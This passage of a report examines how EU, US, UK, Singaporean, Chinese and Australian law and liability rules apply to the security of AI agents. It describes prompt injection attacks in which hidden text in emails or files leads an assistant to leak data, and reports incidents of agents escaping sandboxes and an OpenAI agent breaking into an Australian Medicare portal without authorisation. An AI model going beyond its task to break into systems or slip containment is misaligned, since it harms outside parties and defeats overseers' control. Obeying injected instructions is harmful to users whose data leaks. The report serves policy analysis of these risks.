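When a large customer demands better security, other customers benefit if they use the same code and settings. If the hospital group persuades a developer to fix a vulnerability in a hosted assistant, Dana's firm gets the fix too. But the developer could instead add a control that administrators have to switch on, or include it only in the plan for large organisations. Several office platforms already leave customers to set up guardrails. The hospital group has a security team to do that, and it has no particular reason to insist that the developer protect everyone else by default.

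Maintaining two versions of a product costs money, so developers often give everyone a control if it doesn't inconvenience users. Limits that users dislike are more likely to remain optional. For example, a hospital might want its agent blocked from sending files to new addresses, but the same block might annoy most people at home.

Small firms usually have to accept a developer's standard terms, and people outside the contract have even less influence. EN 304 223 recommends that developers and operators help "affected entities" as well as users after a security incident. It also suggests writing the procedure for this into contracts with users, but Dana's tenants have no such contract.

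## What does the EU Cyber Resilience Act require of agent makers?

Dana's tenants can't negotiate with the developer of her email assistant, but a law can protect them by making security a condition of selling the product. The EU adopted such a law, the *Cyber Resilience Act*, in October 2024. It covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. According to its recitals, the EU acted because products had widespread vulnerabilities that companies patched inconsistently, and because buyers lacked the information to choose secure ones. Anderson's economics of security would predict both problems.

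Under the Act, developers have had to report certain attacks and incidents since 11 September 2026. The requirements for the product itself apply from 11 December 2027, so no agent has to meet them yet.

### The developer's duties

A developer has to start with a risk assessment of the product's intended purpose and any use the developer could reasonably foresee. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), European Commission guidance doesn't let a company judge these risks by its own tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. The product's security has to be appropriate to the risks. This is stricter than the voluntary standard EN 304 223, under which Dana's firm could reject a control because it cost too much.

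Most of the security requirements state an aim and leave the method to the developer. A product must be secure by default, keep out unauthorized users, expose as little as possible to attackers, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. For an agent, a sandbox and limits on outgoing connections would be obvious ways to meet the last two requirements. IBM's testers found two commercial agents that had neither. A developer can agree to weaker terms only for a product tailor-made for a particular business customer.

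The Act also forbids releasing a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The developer must check components from other companies and draw up a software bill of materials. It doesn't have to publish that list, so a customer who wants to check it for a compromised package like LiteLLM may still need a contract term that grants access.

After the sale, the developer has to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Security updates must be free and, where feasible, separate from new features. Consumer products should normally install security updates automatically and let users switch this off. A developer can limit fixes to the newest version if users can move to it without extra cost, which suits agents that change every few days.

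The developer must give outsiders a contact point for reporting flaws, and it can't be only a chatbot. The developer also has to test the product regularly. Orrick reports that this includes considering whether new threats require new tests, so repeating the same tests at fixed intervals isn't enough. CAISI's finding that new attacks succeed far more often than existing ones is a good argument for that rule.

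Before selling the product, the developer documents how it meets the requirements and adds the CE marking, the European sign of conformity. National authorities can then check compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's global annual turnover, according to TechIntelPro's *ArmorCode Delivers First Agentic Platform for EU Cyber Resilience Act Compliance*. In the earlier worked example, a developer saved $2 million by leaving out security controls. A one-in-five chance of a fine above $10 million would be enough to reverse that decision.

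On matters the Act covers, EU countries can't add their own security conditions for selling products. Buyers can still ask for more security than the Act requires, so the hospital group in the earlier example could keep its rule about patients' files.

### Which agents count as products

On 27 July 2026 the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Jones Day expects national authorities and assessment bodies to consult the guidance so that they interpret it consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

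The Act applies to "products with digital elements". Under the guidance, whether software counts as a product depends mainly on where it runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app or browser extension on the user's device is a product, but a web application that people use only through a browser is not, unless it supports a product's functions.

Software on a remote server can also be part of a product, but only if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it and the product's developer designed the software or had it built to order. Most agents depend on a hosted model. When Anthropic supplies both an installed agent and the model behind it, the software that runs the model appears to meet both conditions.

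A start-up that rents another company's model may not be able to leave security to the model's maker. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), treats a ready-made outside service much like a component. In one example, a banking app has a support chat that another company built and operates. The bank must assess the risks from the chat and put controls in its own app, such as keeping the chat away from core banking functions. The start-up would have similar duties if a rented model counts as the same kind of service.

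These rules lead to different results for four common kinds of agent.

| Agent | Covered by the Act? | Class | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop programming agent | Yes | Default | When an update makes it a new product |
| Browser with a built-in agent | Yes | Important, if its main function is browsing | Whether the company can call it an assistant instead |
| Agent used only through a website | Generally no | None | Whether the service also supports an app |
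| Free, self-hosted, open-source agent | Generally no | None | Whether someone makes money from it |

A programming agent that runs on the user's computer is clearly a product. Stricter assessment rules apply only if a product's core functionality matches a category on the Act's lists of "important" and "critical" products. None of the categories describes a programming agent, so the developer can assess its own compliance.

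An update that makes a "substantial modification" to the software turns it into a new product, which needs a new assessment. One example in the recitals is a feature that adds a new kind of input and increases the security risk. Letting an agent read web pages for the first time gives strangers a way to send it instructions, so it would probably count unless the original risk assessment had anticipated it. Replacing the agent's model is harder to classify. Under the March draft, a major change to an outside cloud service doesn't count as a substantial modification of the product that uses it. A start-up whose supplier replaces the model might therefore only have to revise its risk assessment, while a company that replaces its own model might need a full new assessment.

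According to Orrick, later downloads of the same version don't count as a new release. A version first released in November 2027 would therefore not have to meet the design requirements, even if someone downloaded it in 2028. If the developer later made a substantial modification, only the modified part would have to comply, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026).

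### Browsers with agents

The Act lists standalone browsers, such as Comet and Atlas, as important products in the lower of two classes. Their developers can assess compliance themselves only if they follow a harmonised standard that the EU has officially recognised; otherwise an outside body has to take part. No such standard was available for any product on 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The same site's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* gives 31 December 2026 as the expected date for standards on particular product types.

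Once a browser standard exists, the developer could be the only one to examine the agent before release, although the agent can do far more damage than an ordinary browser. Orrick explains that the developer can assess the whole product itself even if the standard covers only the core functionality. It must apply the standard to the browser and add its own measures for risks from other functions.

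A company might also avoid the browser category. A product can have only one core functionality, and Orrick lists advertising, technical documents and conditions of use among the evidence for what it is. A developer could argue that its product is an assistant and that displaying web pages is secondary. An agent sold as an extension for someone else's browser would probably fall into the default class too, even if it could reach the same accounts as an agent sold as a browser. The classification depends on the product's core functionality, not on how much an attacker could do by hijacking the agent.

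### Agents on websites

The Act generally doesn't apply to an agent that a company offers only through its website, since the agent's software runs on the company's servers. If the company also sells a phone app that needs the same servers, the software that supports the app becomes part of a product, and the company has to secure it. Whether the Act covers Dana's assistant could therefore depend on whether her firm installed an app.

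This boundary excludes some of the weaknesses described earlier. For example, the GitHub assistant that IBM tested lacked a sandbox on the provider's side, and the Act would probably not have covered that weakness unless the assistant also supported an installed product.

A separate EU law, NIS2, requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage their security risks. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains that a cloud service supporting a product may have to comply with both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. A small company that offers its agent only on its website could fall outside both.

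### Free software and its stewards

OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, so it would be a product under the Act if someone supplied it commercially. Publishing free, open-source software without making money from it doesn't count as commercial supply. The Act's requirements would therefore not have applied to Peter Steinberger when he released OpenClaw as a personal project, even though its defaults were dangerous.

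Recital 15 treats free software as commercial if it serves to sell other services, or if users must hand over personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. The Act would therefore probably cover a free, open-source programming agent that exists to sell access to its developer's model. Orrick reports that offering optional paid support or a donation link doesn't make software commercial, unless the donation is really a price for using the software.

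Free projects that businesses rely on can still have obligations. An open-source steward is an organisation, often a foundation, that gives sustained support to software intended for commercial use and plays a main part in keeping it viable. Stewards have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities. They face no fines under the Act, but they can't put the CE marking on the software.

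OpenClaw's foundation looks like a steward if businesses build products on the software, as NVIDIA did with NemoClaw. OpenAI's financial support doesn't by itself make the project commercial. Other supporters' position is less clear because the Cybersecurity Coalition says the Commission didn't exempt organisations that give only incidental help.

Anyone who packages OpenClaw and sells it under their own name takes on the full duties of a manufacturer, even for code they didn't write. They would have to look for vulnerabilities in that code, fix them and offer the fixes to the project. This makes the business that earns money from the software responsible for the work, and spares volunteers who might otherwise stop publishing. But it doesn't protect the tens of thousands of people who installed the free version directly. Hosting code on an open repository also doesn't count as selling it,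 so running ClawHub would not in itself have made the project legally responsible for the malicious skills there.

### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one with the "potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions". Prompt injection fits this definition well, since an attacker only has to send Dana an email. Under the March draft, a vulnerability is known if it appears in a prominent public database, if reliable media have reported it prominently, or if the developer has learned of it from a researcher or its own tests. Developers publish how often prompt injection succeeds against their own agents, so it counts as known. On a literal reading, then, nobody could sell an agent that reads strangers' messages, because nobody knows how to remove the weakness.

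The Act probably does not impose a ban that broad. The requirement applies on the basis of the risk assessment, and Sorena, a vendor summarising the Commission's FAQ, says that a developer can take account of controls already in place. If code outside the model stops Dana's assistant from sending files to new addresses, the product may have no exploitable vulnerability of that kind, even though a hidden paragraph can still fool its model. A developer that relied entirely on the model's training would find this much harder to argue.

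The rule therefore makes more sense when applied to particular routes of attack than to language models in general. The file theft that PromptArmor demonstrated in Claude Cowork is an example. A researcher had already reported the underlying flaw, an attack worked in practice, and Anthropic could restrict the route without solving prompt injection. If the Act's product requirements had applied in January 2026, Anthropic would have found it very hard to deny that this was a known exploitable vulnerability.

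It could have replied that Cowork was a research preview. The Act allows companies to release unfinished software for testing if they first assess the risks and comply as far as possible. They may offer it only for as long as they need to test it and gather feedback, but the recitals set no maximum period. If a company kept a popular agent in preview for a year, the authorities would have to decide whether to enforce that limit.

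A developer doesn't always have to fix a known flaw immediately. Freshfields describes weighing the danger, including the flaw's severity and how easily someone could exploit it, against any genuine reason for a short delay. Cowork reached users about three months after the researcher found the flaw, which is hard to call short for a product that reads people's files.

Some risk will remain even after a developer has closed every attack route it knows of. Orrick says the guidance accepts this, but lets companies sell a product only if they have dealt with the remaining risk well enough to meet the requirements. If the available controls can't achieve that, the company may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. For Dana's assistant, this could mean removing its ability to send files to strangers, or separating the part that reads outside mail from the part that can search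 the drive.

Companies may prefer to rely on warnings. A recital suggests that when a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the developer could restrict the product to trusted environments or inform users about the risk. An agent developer might cite this recital to defend advice such as Anthropic's instruction to watch Cowork for suspicious actions. This defence would be weak for an agent sold to handle documents from strangers, because reading untrusted content is its intended use. The experiments on approval prompts also suggest that few users would notice an attack.

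The Act's closest reference to prompt injection is in a recital on products that also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Their developers have to consider outsiders' attempts to alter a system's behaviour, including "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". This supports including prompt injection in the risk assessment, at least for those products, but it doesn't establish how secure an agent must be to be sold. The Commission may publish guidance on the overlap with the AI Act, according to Orrick. Courts haven't applied the rule on known vulnerabilities to an agent, because it doesn't take effect until December 2027.

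### Which attacks companies must report

The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before it began. When a company learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The notices go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

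The time limits start once the company has looked into a suspicious event and is reasonably certain of what happened. The company is expected to investigate promptly, so it can't delay the deadlines by leaving a customer's complaint unread.

A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when a malicious actor has used a flaw in the product to cause a security breach. The breach can affect users "or any other natural or legal persons", so harm to Dana's tenants would count even though they never used the assistant. Good-faith research doesn't trigger the reporting duty, so PromptArmor's demonstration against Cowork and the thousands of successful attacks in Gray Swan's competitions would not have required reports.

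*Vulnerability Coordination* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) compares this concept with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" used in the United States, but it covers product security in general. With agents, it is hard to decide what the flaw is. Suppose Dana's assistant is an installed app and a criminal steals the bank details. If the flaw is the missing check on new recipients, the theft easily fits the definition. But the developer could argue that its product worked as designed and that the model was deceived, much as a person might be. NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI, treats an indirect prompt injection attack as requiring a 24-hour report. It profits from that reading, but the reading is plausible because the Act's test is whether an attacker used a flaw to cause a breach, with no exception for flaws in a model.

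The deadline for the final report also depends on which flaw the developer names. If it names the missing check on new recipients, it can add one within days and then has 14 days to report. If it names the model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions, there is no complete fix to start the 14 days, although a filter or a new restriction might count as a protective measure and do so.

A start-up that rents its model must report a weakness in the model only if attackers have exploited it in the start-up's own product. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company must normally also tell the maker of a faulty component, unless it can confirm that the maker already knows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google know about prompt injection, so the duty to tell the maker will be more useful for specific flaws these companies haven't seen.

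Many thefts will never be reported. The first triage question from SAFECode, an industry group, is whether the company has reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a vulnerability. Dana never learned of the theft, so she could not have reported it to the developer. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more attacks and have to file more notices than one that does little monitoring. From December 2027, the Act partly corrects this by requiring products to record relevant internal activity, but someone still has to read the records.

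Companies must also report severe incidents in their own development or maintenance. The recitals give the example of an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel for security updates. The LiteLLM backdoor was a broadly similar attack.

ENISA's reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, it doesn't record when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so an authority that suspects a late notice will have to rely on the company's own records. The public may not learn for some time whether any notice has involved prompt injection, because the platform keeps notices confidential and ENISA has to report on general trends only every two years. Addleshaw Goddard says everything in the Act except reporting applies from 11 December 2027. That would include the fines, so a developer that doesn't report an attack today appears to risk no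 fine under the Act itself.

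## What do AI laws and consumer protection rules require?

The Cyber Resilience Act may cover Dana's email assistant only if her firm installed an app. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to AI systems whether or not anyone installs them. But its security duties depend on what a system is for or how capable the underlying model is, so they may not apply to an ordinary office assistant.

### Security duties in the AI Act

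Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. The law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Developers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. Prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a document, fits that description, although Article 15 doesn't mention it. The article leaves the choice of controls to the developer.

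Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, so its developer will have to defend it against text hidden in a CV. Dana's assistant is vulnerable to the same trick and can do more damage, but Article 15 doesn't apply to it because sorting office mail isn't a high-risk use.

If Dana's firm started using the assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant would become a high-risk system. The firm would then take over the developer's legal duties for it, and might not realise this. The firm can't rewrite the assistant's code. The original developer would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, for instance in its terms of service.

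Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model with simulated attacks, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. That last duty mainly covers theft of the model and tampering with it. Testing may make the model harder to manipulate, but Article 55 does not require a company to check where an email assistant sends a file, and it places no duties on a start-up that rents the model.

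A general-purpose consumer agent can therefore run on a regulated model without the AI Act requiring the agent itself to be secure. Since August 2026, the agent's developer has had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but this disclosure rule doesn't protect users' files.

EU data protection law gives Dana's tenants more protection. Her firm must secure their personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, and so must a developer that handles the data on the firm's behalf. The firm normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities after it learns of a leak, but Dana never learned of the theft.

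### Later deadlines and a shortcut

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

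Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. The European Commission had proposed starting the duties only once it confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so the duties could now start before the standards are finished.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. The exemption may not last long for agents, which change constantly, but it gives companies a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

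Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that, with some exceptions, the EU's AI Office alone will supervise a system whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities generally supervise systems built on another developer's model. Two nearly identical recruitment agents could therefore have different supervisors if only one uses its developer's own model.

A developer can avoid some duplicate work if its high-risk system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of that Act, the product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it complies with the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. An assessment that covered passwords and updates but ignored attacks on the model would not be enough. The developer must still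 show separately that the system is accurate and robust. A recruitment agent that exists only as a website generally can't use this rule.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal law on the security of software products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies on its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

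The FTC has used both parts of this power in data security cases. It sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into the company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and in 2015 an appeals court confirmed that poor security can be an unfair practice. In 2016 the router maker ASUS settled charges that it had advertised security features while its routers had serious flaws. The settlement required ASUS to set up a security programme and accept outside audits for 20 years.

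This power has limits. In 2017 a court dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim against D-Link, which made routers and cameras, because the agency hadn't identified any consumer the flaws had actually harmed. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order's demand for reasonable security was too vague to enforce. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, though it can fine one that breaks an order.

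If Dana's firm were American, the theft could support a plausible unfairness case. She couldn't see the hidden paragraph, and her tenants had no say in how the assistant worked. The developer would probably argue that the assistant's usefulness outweighed the harm, so the FTC would want to show that a cheap control, such as a check on new recipients, would have prevented it. After D-Link, the agency would have a harder case if a researcher had found the flaw before any thief used it.

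The FTC has started to look at agents. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes how FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's position has developed. In 2024 Ferguson objected to an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency shouldn't punish a developer because customers might misuse a general-purpose tool, and the FTC later withdrew the order. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he compared agents to tools and rejected the idea that companies could shift responsibility onto their agents.

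These positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have been the ones deceiving people, while the customer in a prompt injection attack is usually a victim. Ferguson still opposes new legislation for now because he thinks regulators should try existing law first.

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers agents' safety controls, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law or specify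 which controls other developers need.

The FTC can also make voluntary promises enforceable. If a company publicly promises certain safeguards and doesn't provide them, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise little. Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House a day before the FTC's investigation of AI labs became public (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

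### State laws and federal attempts to override them

Several states have their own security laws. Since 2020, California has required makers of internet-connected devices to include reasonable security features, but the law covers physical devices, not downloaded agents. Massachusetts and New York require businesses that hold residents' personal data to protect it. Those rules would apply to a firm like Dana's, which has little control over how its assistant works.

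Newer state laws cover the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also report certain critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Neither law would require a developer to prevent smaller security failures, such as an assistant emailing bank details to a stranger.

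Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one takes an act of Congress or a successful legal challenge. General data security laws are probably safer from these efforts because they don't single out AI.

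Another executive order, from June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials might learn that a model is good at breaking into networks, but the order sets no requirements for the products that companies build on the model. A company could still sell an agent with no sandbox and no limits on outgoing connections.

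### Britain, Singapore and China

Britain has a binding law for connected devices and voluntary codes for software and AI. Since April 2024, makers of devices such as smart cameras and phones have had to avoid shared default passwords, give a contact for reporting security flaws, and say how long security updates will continue. These duties are specific and easy to check, but they don't cover an agent that a user adds to a phone later. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, suits agents, but companies can ignore it without penalty. It became the basis for the European standard EN 304 223.

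Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and permissions before deploying it, choose points where a person must approve an action, and test and monitor the agent. It warns that people come to trust an automated system too much once it has worked reliably, which is consistent with the evidence on approval prompts. Organisations remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

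Since 2021, China has required companies that supply network products, including software, to report a vulnerability to the government within two days of learning about it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports only once attackers are exploiting a flaw. China's rule could give officials earlier warning, but critics fear that the state will use unpatched flaws for its own hacking. In February 2026, China's industry ministry also warned that OpenClaw could be dangerous with poor settings and urged organisations to check whether their installations were exposed, but it placed no new duty on OpenClaw's developers.

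### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and no outside attacker had hijacked it. The case therefore provides little evidence about the security of products on sale, but it shows what a duty to report incidents could change.

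Documents released by the Australian government give the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

1. On 19 June the agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI's staff. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It retrieved both public and non-public files.
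2. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of billions of earlier agent runs.
3. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws. It wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.
4. The agency that runs the portal noticed the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

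OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach, then at least another 29 to report it. If it had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of learning of it, the deadline the Cyber Resilience Act sets for a company's fuller notice, Australia would have heard by 15 August at the latest, 26 days sooner than it did. During those 26 days, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. A designated recipient for the report could also have saved some of the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

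The same deadline would not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed what its agent had done. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in Coker's (2026) *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, concluded that other organisations shouldn't expect to notice such behaviour without dedicated monitoring. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor.

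Existing reporting duties might well have missed a similar case. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty covers flaws in a company's own product, but here the agent exploited a flaw in someone else's server. California's law mainly covers incidents involving injury or catastrophic risk. A new duty would therefore need to cover more kinds of incident, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside system. But a duty to report all "misaligned behaviour" could overwhelm officials with trivial cases, since a company may review billions of runs.

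The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), judged the speed and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. The review recommended considering mandatory reporting with deadlines.

On 10 November the Australian government said it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the government plans to require security controls during development and deployment, independent tests of models, published safety frameworks and prompt notice of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked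 where the government would find people qualified to do the testing.

Australia's proposal would apply to companies that develop and operate the most advanced AI models (frontier models), according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. It may therefore not cover a start-up selling an email assistant built on another company's model. The government hadn't set a date for introducing the legislation when it announced the plan, but Information Age now expects it in 2027.

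The review also suggested a new crime, which Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes as a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if its model did harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Hacking laws often require intent, and OpenAI had asked its agent to do research, not to break in. The law professor Paul Ohm described a similar problem with American hacking law to a Senate subcommittee, according to Zweifel-Keegan. A case under the proposed offence would depend mainly on the company's precautions, so a court would have to decide which precautions were reasonable for an agent.

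### Duties by jurisdiction

| Measure | Binding? | Who is bound | Specific engineering required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Developers of high-risk systems | Resilience to attack, by methods the developer chooses |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Testing with simulated attacks and protection of the model itself |
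| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting now, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Makers of connected devices and installed software | Secure defaults and updates, with most methods left open |
| US: FTC Act | Yes | Most businesses | No, unless the FTC obtains an order against a company |
| California: SB 53 | Yes | Developers of the most advanced models | No, mainly publication and reporting |
| UK: connected-product law | Yes | Makers and sellers of connected devices | Yes, on default passwords, but not for downloaded agents |
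| UK: AI security code | No | Nobody | Recommendations only |
| Singapore: agentic AI framework | No | Nobody | Recommendations only |
| China: vulnerability rules | Yes | Suppliers of network products, including software | Repair and reporting of flaws, but no particular agent controls |
| Australia: planned AI law | Not yet | Companies that develop and operate frontier models | Security controls, with details still to come |

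## Would liability for damage make companies invest in security?

The laws described so far mostly tell companies what to do before anything goes wrong. Liability applies afterwards, by letting a victim claim compensation from the company responsible. It leaves the choice of controls to the company, which can add a sandbox, restrict recipients, drop a risky feature, or pay the claims. This is an advantage over a mandate, because a developer usually knows better than a regulator which control would work in its product. But liability affects a company's decisions only if the company expects to pay, and software makers have rarely had to.

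### Negligence and strict liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so harms someone it had a duty to protect. American courts often use a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Leaving out the $4 million controls in the earlier example would be negligent by that test. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

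Negligence and strict liability both encourage a company to take precautions that are worth their cost. They differ in who pays for the harm that remains. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution, hidden instructions in strangers' emails still cause an average of €3 of harm per user each year, and that letting the assistant act on those emails earns the developer €2 per user. Under a negligence rule, the developer owes nothing for the remaining harm and keeps the feature. Under strict liability, it would lose €1 per user, so it would drop or narrow the feature.

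The legal economist Steven Shavell set out this difference in 1980. It matters for agents because nobody can yet rule out prompt injection. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. But strict liability can also lead developers to remove features that are worth having. If users valued the feature at €5, its benefit would exceed the €3 of harm, but a developer that could charge at most €2 for it would remove it.

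### Why software makers have rarely paid

Software contracts usually disclaim most promises about quality and cap damages, often at roughly what the customer paid. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta capped damages in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, but few customers can afford that kind of lawsuit.

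A contract between Dana's firm and the developer doesn't bind her tenants, whose bank details the assistant leaked. The tenants could sue for negligence, but many courts reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, meaning lost money without an injury or damaged property. Judges made this rule partly to prevent one mistake from leading to unlimited claims. The rule has exceptions, and in 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of the hospital group UPMC sue over stolen personal data, although their losses were financial. But they were suing the organisation that held the data, not a software maker.

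The tenants would also have to prove what caused their losses. If a thief empties a tenant's account, she has to show that he got her details from Dana's email and not from some other breach. To blame the developer, she would need logs she has never seen, and the model can respond differently when given the same text again.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes some of these obstacles. It replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. It covers products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this cut-off, which is one day earlier than the original.

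Software is a product under the Directive even if customers use it only through the cloud. Dana's assistant would therefore qualify even without an installed app, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act would cover it only with one. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, whoever built it. If a defective model caused the damage, the victim can also claim from the model's maker, unless the maker proves that the fault lay in the agent's design.

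The victim still has to prove that the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. The European Union's recitals confirm that a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and that a warning can't make a defective product safe. A developer therefore couldn't defend a dangerous agent merely by showing that it had told users to watch for suspicious actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that, in a case about false AI search summaries, a German court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves.

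Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from their own update, or if they failed to supply a security update while they still controlled the product. They can still use the defence if the owner didn't install an update they supplied.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, given the science of the time. That defence won't help developers much with prompt injection, because they have known about it for years. It doesn't cover known defects, even ones that are hard to fix. A developer would do better to argue that its agent wasn't defective, since the public can't reasonably expect protection that no engineer knows how to provide.

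The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

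From December 2027, a victim could find it easier to prove her case if the agent lacks the activity records that the Cyber Resilience Act requires, because their absence could breach a mandatory rule.

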